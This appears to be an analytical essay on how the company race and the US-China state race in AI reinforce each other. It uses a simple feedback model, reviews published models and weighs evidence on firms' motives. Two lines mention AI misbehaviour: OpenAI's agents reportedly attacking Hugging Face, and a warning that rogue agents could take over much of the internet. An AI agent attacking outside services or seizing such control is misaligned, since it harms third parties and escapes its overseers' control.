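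The refusal also suggests that AI companies have limited influence over American policy. OpenAI and Anthropic had cited China to officials for years, and the government granted part of what they asked for. When they asked for restraint, officials cited China in refusing. This weakens the view that the race with China is mainly a story the industry tells for its own benefit, since politicians now use the same argument against two of the industry's leading companies.

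However, Nvidia, Meta and many investors preferred fewer limits, so the government may have been siding with one group of companies against another. Trump also said he doubted that the danger was real, which would give him no reason to slow down even if China were far behind.

Beijing's position is harder to judge. Chinese companies are behind, so a common limit on the pace of development would tend to preserve the American lead, and Amodei had combined his proposal with tighter controls on China. Gao could therefore reject the call and still care about safety. A better test would be for the United States to offer to slow its own developers by a stated amount, without new chip controls, if China did the same and accepted inspectors. Washington has made no such offer in public.

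## A simple model of two coupled races

In 2025, American politicians treated a Chinese company's AI model as a reason to hurry, and in 2026 they cited China again when they refused to slow American companies down. Cases like these show that each race can speed up the other, but not how strongly. The model below makes that question precise, using invented numbers for illustration.

It belongs to a family of equations that the English mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson developed to describe arms races. In his equations, a country arms faster when its rival has more weapons or when it has grievances of its own, and more slowly when its existing weapons already cost it a lot. Once both arsenals stop changing, the equations reduce to a simpler pair. The model uses that pair, with the company race and the state race in place of the two countries:

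x = x0 + b·y

y = y0 + a·x

- x is the intensity of the company race, meaning how hard developers push by spending more, releasing models sooner and cutting tests short.
- y is the intensity of the state race, meaning how hard the two governments push through funding, military contracts and controls on each other.
- x0 is the intensity the company race would have without any state race. It comes from competition for customers, capital and talent.
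- y0 is the intensity the state race would have if governments ignored what AI companies did.
- b is how strongly companies react to the state race. If b is 0.5, each extra unit of y adds half a unit to x. Public money, contracts and the deregulation that Abiri criticises all raise b.
- a is how strongly governments react to the company race, for example when a rival country's model alarms them or when companies lobby them.

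Substituting the second equation into the first gives x = x0 + b·y0 + ab·x, so x = (x0 + b·y0)/(1 − ab). Similarly, y = (y0 + a·x0)/(1 − ab). The product ab is the share of any increase in one race that comes back to it after passing through the other.

### A worked example

Suppose x0 and y0 are both 1, a is 0.4 and b is 0.5. Then ab is 0.2, x is 1.5/0.8 = 1.875, and y is 1.4/0.8 = 1.75.

The races reach these levels in steps. Both start at 1. Companies react to the state race and governments react to the company race, which raises x to 1.5 and y to 1.4. Each side then reacts to the other's new level, raising x to 1.7 and y to 1.6. The steps keep shrinking until the races settle, with an amplification of 0.875 for the companies and 0.75 for the states.

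| Change to the example | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.875 | 1.75 |
| States have no reasons of their own to compete (y0 = 0) | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| Companies stop reacting to the state race (b = 0) | 1 | 1.4 |
| Governments stop reacting to the company race (a = 0) | 1.5 | 1 |

If the United States and China lost every independent reason to compete, the company race, x, would slow by a third but stay above 1. Governments would still react to companies, and companies would still react to governments. Cutting the link from states to companies slows the company race more but slows the state race much less. None of these changes brings x below 1, because they leave commercial competition unchanged. Only a change that lowers x0, such as a waiting period that binds every developer, would do that.

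### What happens when the links are strong

If x0 and y0 stay at 1 and the two links are equally strong, both races settle at 1/(1 − a).

| a and b | ab | x and y |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 100 |

As ab approaches 1, the links matter more relative to the original causes. When a and b are both 0.9, removing the states' own reasons to compete lowers x from 10 to about 5.3, while cutting the link from states to companies lowers x to 1.

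When ab is 1 or more, the races never settle, because each reaction is at least as large as the one before. Real races would run into limits. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) describes a country and its adversary building up AI with limited chips, electricity, water and skilled workers. Clancy and Naugle expect growth to be fast at first and then level off as these run short. Foreign supplies can delay the limit, and an adversary can try to make it come sooner. Their model is a causal diagram without numbers, so it doesn't show where the limits lie.

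### Separate, coupled and merged races

The model gives exact meanings to three claims that people often blur:

- The races are separate if a and b are both near zero. Each then runs at the speed its own causes give it.
- They are coupled if at least one link is clearly above zero but ab is well below 1. Each race still has a life of its own, and weakening one cause has a limited effect.
- They are merged if ab is near 1. Most of the intensity then comes from the races reacting to each other.

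There is no natural cut-off between coupled and merged races, so anyone using the terms has to choose one. A reasonable threshold for concern might be an ab of 0.5, where feedback doubles the effect of any outside push.

The main accounts of the rivalry also imply different parameter values. Aschenbrenner sees companies mainly as the means by which states compete, which implies a large y0 and a large b. Ó hÉigeartaigh's view implies a large x0 and a large a, but a small y0 because he doubts that China is racing for a decisive advantage. The AI Now Institute's claim that the races have fused implies that ab is near 1.

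### Why two rising races do not reveal the links

Suppose someone could measure both races and found x at 1.875 and y at 1.75. Four quite different worlds would produce exactly these numbers.

| World | x0 | y0 | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate races | 1.875 | 1.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Only companies react | 1 | 1.75 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Only governments react | 1.875 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Both react | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

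Watching the races for longer does not help. Each new date adds two measurements, x and y, but also two unknowns, because x0 and y0 may have changed. Both races could also rise for a shared reason. Better chips, for example, might make both companies and governments more ambitious, even if neither paid attention to the other. Economists call this difficulty an identification problem.

A shock to only one race can solve this problem. Suppose an event raises x0 by 1 and has no other direct effect. In the example where both react, x rises by 1.25 and y by 0.5. The state race rose only in response to x, so a = 0.5/1.25 = 0.4. Finding b requires an event that directly affects only the state race.

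This estimate of a is correct only if the shock directly affects one race. If the same event also raised y0 by 0.5, x would rise by about 1.56 and y by 1.125. Dividing the rise in y by the rise in x would then give 0.72, almost twice the true value of a. DeepSeek's R1 may have directly affected both races, because it was a commercial product that officials also took as a sign of China's strength.

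### Published models of competing companies

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI. A safety threshold, representing progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed. If the more capable company gets ahead of the threshold, both companies face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each company earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does.

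The result depends on how dangerous it is to outrun the threshold. If the danger is low, both companies race. If it is high, permanent racing is no longer stable, because even a company whose rival never slows down gains by holding back for a while. At intermediate levels of danger, both racing and pacing are stable, and each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In one example of this case, a leader that slows down against a rival that never does earns about 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced. It therefore races, although both companies would be better off if both held back.

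Pacing is harder to sustain if companies can hide their newest models, because a company that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. It is easier when safety progress is faster and companies are more patient. Fudenberg and Koh leave governments out of their model, although they think their results might also apply to the United States and China. The companies in the model care only about their own lost profits, and pacing would be easier if they also cared about harm to others.

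The simple model treats x0 as a fixed number, but in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, the same companies in the same conditions could have a high or low x0. A credible promise could then slow the company race without changing anyone's commercial interests.

Gan models three developers both when they race and when they share a common limit on research. The model measures danger as accumulated hazard, on a scale where 1.39 means a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A racing developer accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers the hazard by about 0.083. Of this, 0.0025 comes from impatience for future profits, 0.005 from each developer counting only a third of the danger it adds, and 0.075 from competition for a commercial prize. Under the common limit, developers would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.0025.

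These shares depend on the order in which the causes are removed. Removing the contest first closes 91 per cent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and a common rule, but removing it second closes only 39 per cent, because the causes multiply each other. The figures fall to 69 and 20 per cent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75.

Gan's model also has an identification problem. It assumes that racing developers spend half their computing power on research, and sets the strength of the contest to whatever explains that figure. That strength therefore includes the effect of anything else that makes developers hurry, so any fear of China would be counted as commercial competition. Even within the contest, the figure doesn't determine how much of the hurry comes from the size of the prize and how much from the advantage of arriving early.

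### Published models of competing governments

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The choice depends on how far ahead one state is, how much the winner gains, how uncertain the technology is, and how bad it would be to lose control of it. There are four possible outcomes:

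1. Both states pause, because they fear catastrophe more than defeat.
2. Both race, which is most likely when they are almost level.
3. Both would prefer a joint pause, but each will race if it expects the other to.
4. The leader pauses and the state behind races to overtake it.

Roussel and colleagues conclude that a pause can serve a state's own interest if losing control would do enough harm. They concede that the room for a pause currently looks limited, but argue that it is growing as more people worry about the danger. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe. The model contains no companies, although Patell and Guest acknowledge that in the United States, companies currently seem to have the strongest drive to build powerful AI.

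*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) comes closest to including both races. In the model, one country leads and another follows six months behind, with most of the follower's early progress coming from the leader's ideas. Gan tests rules for the leader's own developers while the follower races. If there were no foreign rival, the developers' best common rule would devote 0.06 per cent of computing power to research on new capabilities. When the follower is racing, that rule would let it overtake the leader after about 14 months. To keep the lead to the end, the developers would need to devote at least 0.85 per cent.

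Some domestic rules backfire. A monthly ceiling on risk lowers the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe from 75 to 65 per cent, but raises the overall chance of one from 80 to 97 per cent. The ceiling slows the leader when its AI is already very capable, so the follower can catch up while using weaker safeguards. These figures assume that the danger ends as soon as one country finishes.

Gan also considers a joint pause, again with invented payoffs. Each government gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race, but 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other doesn't respond. A 32 per cent chance of catching a cheating government in time is enough to deter cheating. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a government that cheats needs less and less time to catch up. Monitoring must therefore improve, and after about 19 months it costs more than the governments think the agreement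 is worth. Doubling the cost of monitoring makes an agreement impossible from the start.

In this model, Gan's companies follow a common rule and do not compete with each other. Nothing in the model corresponds to a or b, because there is no rivalry between companies that could alarm a government or that a government could intensify.

Other models include companies and governments, but treat governments as regulators. *Both eyes open (2023)* assumes that good regulators affect every company equally, which would not hold if countries set different requirements. *Trust AI Regulation? (2024)* recommends modelling competition between groups of countries with different rules, but does not do so.

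### What the simple model omits

The simple model includes both races but leaves out most of what the published models explain. No one in it makes choices, risks a disaster, or is ahead or behind. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people playing an AI race seemed to take more or fewer risks depending on whether they were ahead and what their opponent had just done. The simple model cannot capture these changes because a and b are fixed.

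The two intensities also have no obvious unit. Richardson could count military spending, but AI has many civilian uses. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), these civilian uses are the main reason most scholars do not consider AI competition as a whole an arms race. Adding all companies together also hides that American developers mostly have to respond to each other.

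A link can also be negative. When Beijing kept Alibaba and ByteDance from buying Nvidia's chips, the state race slowed those companies down. If b were −0.25 in the worked example, x would be about 0.68, below the level commercial competition alone would produce. The true b combines positive and negative effects and may differ between the United States and China.

Finally, the equations describe where the races settle but not how long they take to settle. A legislature, for example, may need a year to pass a law, so measuring y only a few weeks after a shock to the company race would probably underestimate a.

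## How to tell commercial from geopolitical motives

In the model of two coupled races, b measures how strongly companies react to the rivalry between governments. Estimating b requires knowing whether a company hurried, lobbied or turned customers away because of China or because of its competitors. Much of what companies do fits both explanations, since releasing a better model sooner helps a company against its competitors and its country against a rival. The six indicators below cover situations in which the two motives should lead to different behaviour.

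| Indicator | Data source | Under a commercial motive | Under a geopolitical motive | Main confounder | Latest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals named to investors and to officials | Prospectuses and annual reports; letters to government | China for officials, American competitors for investors | Chinese rivals for both | Companies list every risk for investors, and officials ask about national leadership | Anthropic, October 2026: cloud providers as competitors; China mostly as a source of restrictions, theft and supply risks |
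| Whose release a company answers | Release dates and earlier announcements | The closest competitor's, whatever its nationality | A Chinese one sooner than an equally good American one | Releases often fall close together by chance | A new American leader about every seven weeks; Chinese models about seven months behind |
| Position when profit and security diverge | Testimony, letters, lobbying records | Follows revenue | Supports the costly measure | The measure may hurt a competitor more | December 2026: Nvidia defends chip sales abroad |
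| Revenue given up for a stated security reason | Earnings reports, company statements | None, or very little | A loss the company could have avoided | Government pressure, or a hidden business benefit | Anthropic, September 2025: low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Behaviour as relations ease or worsen | Dates of summits and controls, compared with sales, spending and releases | Sales follow the rules, and development keeps its pace | Development speeds up or slows down with the tension | Long contracts delay any change | Google and Anthropic released new frontier models after the September 2026 summit |
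| Private investment and government AI spending | Company filings, budgets | Private money far exceeds public money | Governments supply a large or growing share | Tax breaks, classified budgets, state-backed investors | United States: four companies planned $725 billion for 2026. China: about $59 billion a year for a state data-centre network |

Some signs of a company's motives are easier to fake than others. A company can name any rival it likes in a letter, but it gives up revenue it could have kept only if something else matters more to it.

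### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, lets readers compare what a frontier developer tells investors with what it tells officials. Because shareholders can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, companies take more care with it than with a letter to the White House, but they also list almost every risk they can think of. Anthropic's risk factors fill more than 90 pages, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, so a single mention of China proves little.

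Among these risks, Anthropic warned that the big cloud providers it relies on also compete with it, and could favour their own models in pricing or access to computing capacity. It also warned that its own safety measures might let less cautious competitors improve their models faster. The second warning, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, could apply to a company in any country. The comparison with a Chinese competitor comes from the newspaper, which notes that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5.

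*The China Clause*, from the newsletter CTB with Zhou Zhou (2026), sorts the passages on China in Anthropic's prospectus into five themes: geopolitics and regulation, lost customers and markets, data rules, chips and export controls, and cyberattacks. Some of the risks come from policies that Anthropic had asked for in March 2025, when it wanted tighter chip controls and export restrictions on certain model weights. The prospectus warned that chip controls had already affected how suppliers allocate chips worldwide and could change what Anthropic pays for computing power. It also disclosed that the Commerce Department had imposed export restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Anthropic suspended access for all customers until the department lifted the restrictions, and warned that similar ones could return.

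This could mean that Anthropic supports controls despite their cost, which would fit a geopolitical motive. But the company could also expect to gain more from weaker Chinese competitors than it loses from the controls, and the filing gives no estimate of the gain or the loss.

Anthropic also made the China argument in its prospectus, warning that stricter rules in the United States and other Western countries could let competitors in less regulated places move faster. OpenAI made a similar point to the White House in support of preemption, whereas Anthropic supports binding rules and was describing a risk to its business. Companies can use the same argument to lobby or to disclose a risk, so readers cannot tell the motive from the wording.

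Anthropic's commercial rivals are more prominent in what it told investors about slowing down. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He also takes it to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its models learn to improve their successors. Amodei wants the law to slow that process, so the prospectus is in tension with his essays.

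### Private and public money

Most of the money spent on AI in the United States is private. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026. No single figure covers all federal spending on AI, and part of the military budget is classified, but the known sums are much smaller. The Pentagon's July 2025 awards to four developers were worth at most $800 million. Even the $32 billion a year that Schmidt's commission wanted for non-military AI research by 2026 would have been about 4 per cent of the $725 billion.

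Hogarth expected AI spending to rise more than tenfold if states invested seriously. It has, but private companies have supplied most of the money. The $725 billion is roughly 24 to 36 times the $20–30 billion that the largest technology companies spent on AI in 2016. The newer figure covers all capital spending, not only AI, but the increase is too large for that alone to explain.

Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing and infrastructure. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, more than the $59 billion a year that Beijing has earmarked on average for its national network of data centres. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Anthropic's includes the cost of serving customers and building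 is cheaper in China. Adding Anthropic's commitments to the cloud companies' investment would count some data centres twice, because Anthropic rents capacity that Google and Amazon build.

State money matters more in China, where the planned data-centre network would cost about six times as much each year as the country's total private AI investment in 2024. Private investment has probably grown a great deal since then. DeepSeek alone raised more than $23 billion in 2026, although state-backed institutions joined its October round and it is unclear how much of that money was private.

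These figures suggest that commercial expectations drive American spending and that the Chinese state could influence the pace of its companies more directly. They are weaker evidence about individual companies. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion* puts the total Anthropic raised at $107.3 billion, including a private sale of shares. Most people who bought those shares presumably wanted a profit, but Amodei could still spend the money on keeping the United States ahead of China. Spending totals also leave out permits, land and tax credits, which are common forms of American public help.

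### Nvidia on chip exports

Nvidia names Huawei as a rival to both investors and officials. Its February 2024 annual report listed Huawei among its competitors, and in December 2026 Jensen Huang told Congress that export controls give Huawei a protected home market. Because Nvidia tells both audiences about Huawei, Huang's worry is probably sincere, but any chipmaker would worry about a strong competitor for commercial reasons alone.

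Nvidia's product launches for China responded more to American export controls than to competitors, since the company designed chips such as the H20 to comply with those controls. A company trying to hold China back would have had no reason to do this, unless it shared the view of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that Chinese dependence on American chips helps the United States.

Profit and security conflict most directly over chip sales, and on that issue Huang has argued since at least 2023 for the policy that would bring Nvidia more revenue. He accepts that national security must set some limits, but he gives up little by saying so because the government sets them anyway.

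Nvidia has lost revenue because of security policy, but mostly because the government forced it to. The halt to Hopper shipments in November 2026 is harder to interpret. It came within days of Huang's resignation and the new rule on remote access, so political pressure is at least as likely an explanation as concern for security. Other orders also made the loss easier to bear.

As relations eased, Nvidia's licensed sales to China picked up in the quarter that included the September summit. But those sales also needed Beijing's permission, so they show that Nvidia sells when both governments allow it, as a commercial company would.

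The spending comparison supports the same conclusion. Private cloud companies buy most of Nvidia's chips, and Beijing has barred foreign AI chips from data centres it pays for.

A commercial motive explains almost all of this. The only geopolitical claim is that sales keep China dependent on the United States. Huang may well believe it, but Nvidia would have had good reason to do the same things even if he did not.

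### OpenAI after DeepSeek R1

| Indicator | Evidence | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals named | The March 2025 letter named DeepSeek and the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI has not yet published a prospectus. | Incomplete |
| Release answered | Altman promised to bring some releases forward, but o3-mini arrived on its earlier schedule. | Unclear |
| Profit against security | OpenAI wanted chips to go to more friendly countries and fewer rules for itself. | No conflict to test |
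| Revenue given up | None for a reason connected with China, where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT. | Weakly commercial |
| Changing relations | OpenAI called for mandatory regulation about two weeks before the September 2026 summit, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. | Neither motive |
| Private and public money | Stargate planned up to $500 billion of private investment. The Pentagon award was worth up to $200 million. | Commercial |

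R1 had a clearer effect on what OpenAI told officials than on what it released. Within eight weeks of R1's release, OpenAI was citing DeepSeek in its case for federal preemption, protection from copyright claims and public help with infrastructure. It had already argued in 2024, during the fight over SB 1047, that a federal framework would keep the United States competitive with China, so R1 gave it new evidence for a request it had already made. This looks strategic, but a company that had sincerely feared China all along would also have used R1 as evidence.

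Altman told the public much the same thing that OpenAI told the White House. He said on Reddit that the company would have less of a lead than before, which was unlikely to appeal to customers or investors. This is some evidence that he meant it, but it does not show that he cared about the American lead and not only OpenAI's.

The commercial threat from open models grew later. On Vercel, a platform that sends developers' requests to different AI models, open models' share of the text processed rose from 13 per cent in April 2026 to more than half in August, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of customers' spending there. In July OpenAI cut the price of one of its flagship models by 80 per cent. Cheap Chinese models may have contributed to that decision, but a company would respond the same way to cheap American models.

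OpenAI may sell shares to the public as early as 2027, and its prospectus would fill the main gap in the table. The March 2025 letter will look more sincere if the prospectus gives DeepSeek and Moonshot as much attention as Google and Anthropic, and less sincere if it barely mentions the two Chinese companies as competitors. In the second case, OpenAI could reply that it feared China as a threat to the United States and its American rivals as a threat to its business.

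### Three events as natural experiments

A natural experiment is an event that changes one thing for reasons unrelated to the outcome, so researchers can treat it somewhat like a laboratory test. In the model, they can use a shock to the company race to estimate *a*, how strongly governments react to companies, and a shock to the state race to estimate *b*.

DeepSeek's release of R1 put pressure on American companies, so Washington's reaction should be evidence about a. Two apparent reactions came too early to be strong evidence. Trump announced Stargate on 21 January 2025 and ordered the AI Action Plan two days later, before R1 alarmed investors on 27 January. The remaining reactions are Trump's remark about a "wake-up call", the House committee's report on DeepSeek, and perhaps the April ban on H20 sales. These suggest that a is above zero, but they are not enough to estimate its size,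 because officials also took R1 as a sign of China's national strength.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place on Epoch AI's index two months after DeepSeek released R1, but unlike R1, it caused no alarm in Washington. US officials therefore seem to react to foreign companies' progress rather than to the company race as a whole, so a model that uses a single parameter a for their reaction to all companies is too simple.

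Washington banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, allowed them again in August, approved the stronger H200 in December and restricted remote access to chips in November 2026. The April ban is the best test of how companies react to a policy change, because Nvidia had opposed such limits. The December approval is a weaker test, because Nvidia had lobbied for it and so helped cause the change whose effects a researcher would want to measure.

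Beijing's pressure on Chinese buyers helped keep sales of Nvidia's H20 chip small after Washington allowed them again. A researcher who looked only at American policy would wrongly conclude from those sales that Nvidia had little interest in selling. The American controls and Beijing's own rules also pushed some Chinese developers towards Huawei's chips, which slowed DeepSeek at first. Nobody appears to have tested whether American developers changed their pace after any of these decisions, so we can learn little about b in the United States from this episode.

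Relations between the United States and China improved in 2026, but after the September summit Google kept releasing frontier models, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. This suggests that American companies were not hurrying mainly because of China, since better relations should have let them slow down. Anthropic did postpone its next training run, but Amodei linked the delay to safety.

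There are at least three reasons not to conclude that b is small. The thaw was shallow, and the Commerce Department tightened chip rules less than two months after the summit. Companies also cannot change course quickly. Anthropic, for example, must pay for much of its computing capacity whatever happens to its business. Finally, competition probably intensified that autumn for other reasons, as AI began to speed up AI research and Anthropic prepared to sell shares. In the worked example, a thaw that halved the states' own reasons to compete (y0) would lower x by about 0.31. If x0 rose by a quarter at the same time, x would not change, and an observer would wrongly conclude that companies had ignored the thaw.

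A slowdown in AI development during a thaw in US-China relations could be just as misleading. The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* reports that some of Anthropic's suppliers depend on outside lenders to build capacity. If those lenders withdrew, development might slow for reasons unrelated to diplomacy.

Max (2025) argues in *High vs. Low AGI* that commercial AI follows quarterly earnings and product releases, while AI built for states responds to geopolitical events. If he is right, companies will probably take little notice of summits. He draws on a study of how trade and energy cooperation between the European Union and Russia continued during a security crisis. His paper is conceptual and does not test these claims. OpenAI also sells its models to both consumers and the Pentagon, so both may influence its release schedule.

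The companies' call for pacing also tests whether governments hurry because companies do. If so, governments might relax when companies propose to slow down. Washington refused, citing China. But the companies had mostly proposed a slowdown without carrying one out, so a government responding to their actions would have had little reason to relax.

When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone", according to Fortune (2026). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, records a joint statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development. The signatories included chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Their request for help with rivals at home and abroad is evidence that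 they thought both commercial and geopolitical competition were stopping them from slowing down. But executives who wanted to look responsible without slowing down first would make the same request.

### What the indicators cannot show

Public statements are weak evidence of motive because people tailor them to an audience. In September 2026 Amodei warned that badly behaved AI agents could take over much of the internet within a year. thezvi thinks that Anthropic's prospectus, a month later, played down such dangers to make the company sound normal. NDTV Profit notes that the filing does mention catastrophic and existential risks. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a filing can include a risk without emphasizing it.

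A company can also act from both motives, as Anthropic may have done when it stopped serving Chinese-owned companies. Even a measure of the revenue it lost would not show how much each motive influenced the decision.

A company's motive, even when well established, is a poor guide to the effects of its actions. A developer that releases a model early because it fears Google puts as much pressure on Chinese developers as one that fears DeepSeek. In the model, b measures how companies respond to the state race, whether their executives are patriotic or merely want the contracts. Motives matter more for predicting what would make a company stop. A company that hurries because of China might stop after an agreement with Beijing, while one that hurries because of Google would need a rule that also binds Google.

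People inside a company also disagree. Altman said that not everyone at OpenAI shared his view of open models, and OpenAI employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon while their employer was taking on classified work. Anthropic's ownership makes its motive especially hard to define. Its seven founders share a single special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the directors, and the law requires the company to balance shareholders' interests with those of other people and its public purpose. These groups could support the same decision for different reasons.

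### Why sincere belief looks like strategy

According to Amadori and colleagues, people who expect a decisive advantage believe that once AI can do most AI research, progress will compound and even a small lead will grow until nobody can catch up. Someone who believes this should want to raise as much money as possible, release and improve models quickly, deny China advanced chips, avoid rules that cause delay and help the armed forces use AI. A chief executive who cared only about profit would want nearly all the same things. The belief is also hard to disprove because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, AI is harder to count than planes or missiles.

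The same theory appeals to investors. In an essay on DeepSeek, Amodei wrote that AI companies in democracies must have better models than China's "if we want to prevail", and that a temporary lead could become a durable one. Anthropic had already used the idea of an uncatchable lead in its pitch to investors, but there the lead was over other companies. Amodei could believe both versions. A person can also come to believe an argument because it suits his business, without intending to mislead anyone.

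The two motives would lead to different choices if an American company could help a domestic competitor in a way that hurt its own business. Someone who mainly wanted the United States to stay ahead should not mind much which American company leads, and so should be willing to share security methods or computing capacity with a rival that was moving ahead, while someone who mainly wanted profit would refuse. Someone sincerely concerned about the American lead should also keep the same position after a change in business model, and should ask for less protection when that lead grows. Qian found that people in Washington could not say how large a lead would be enough, so officials may also fail that last test.

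### Evidence from inside companies

Internal documents would help most, because their authors were usually trying to make decisions and not to persuade the public. Four kinds would be especially useful:

- Release calendars from before and after a rival's launch, with the reasons for any change.
- Internal forecasts of Chinese progress, to compare with the forecasts in policy letters. If a company told officials that China was months away and told its own staff that it was years away, the letter was strategic.
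- Drafts of policy submissions. A request that existed before anyone attached China to it probably had another origin.
- Records of policies that a company considered and rejected because they would have helped the country but hurt the business.

Leaks and photographs have already made a few private documents public. Zuckerberg's 2018 notes showed that he had prepared the China argument as a defence against a break-up of Facebook. In a 2025 memo on Gulf investment, Amodei privately told his staff that he was willing to compromise on a geopolitical principle to keep up with competitors. That he admitted this in private makes it harder to believe that the principle was only for show, but he still put competition first.

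Testimony is less candid, since witnesses prepare it with lawyers, but lying to Congress is a crime and legislators can ask follow-up questions. Huang admitted in December 2026 that computers containing Nvidia's chips had reached China illegally, though he had no commercial reason to do so. Legislators could ask other chief executives more pointed questions, such as whether a Chinese model has ever led them to change a release date.

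Lawsuits can force companies to hand over emails that they would never publish. The court record in the Pentagon case showed that Amodei gave the same reasons for his two limits in private emails to Emil Michael as Anthropic gave in public. But emails to an opponent are still a form of negotiation, so messages among colleagues would be better evidence. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI revealed some of those. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Musk that if someone was going to develop advanced AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email predates Beijing's AI plan by two years, so it does not show what Altman thought about DeepSeek, but OpenAI's internal messages from the last week of January 2025 might.
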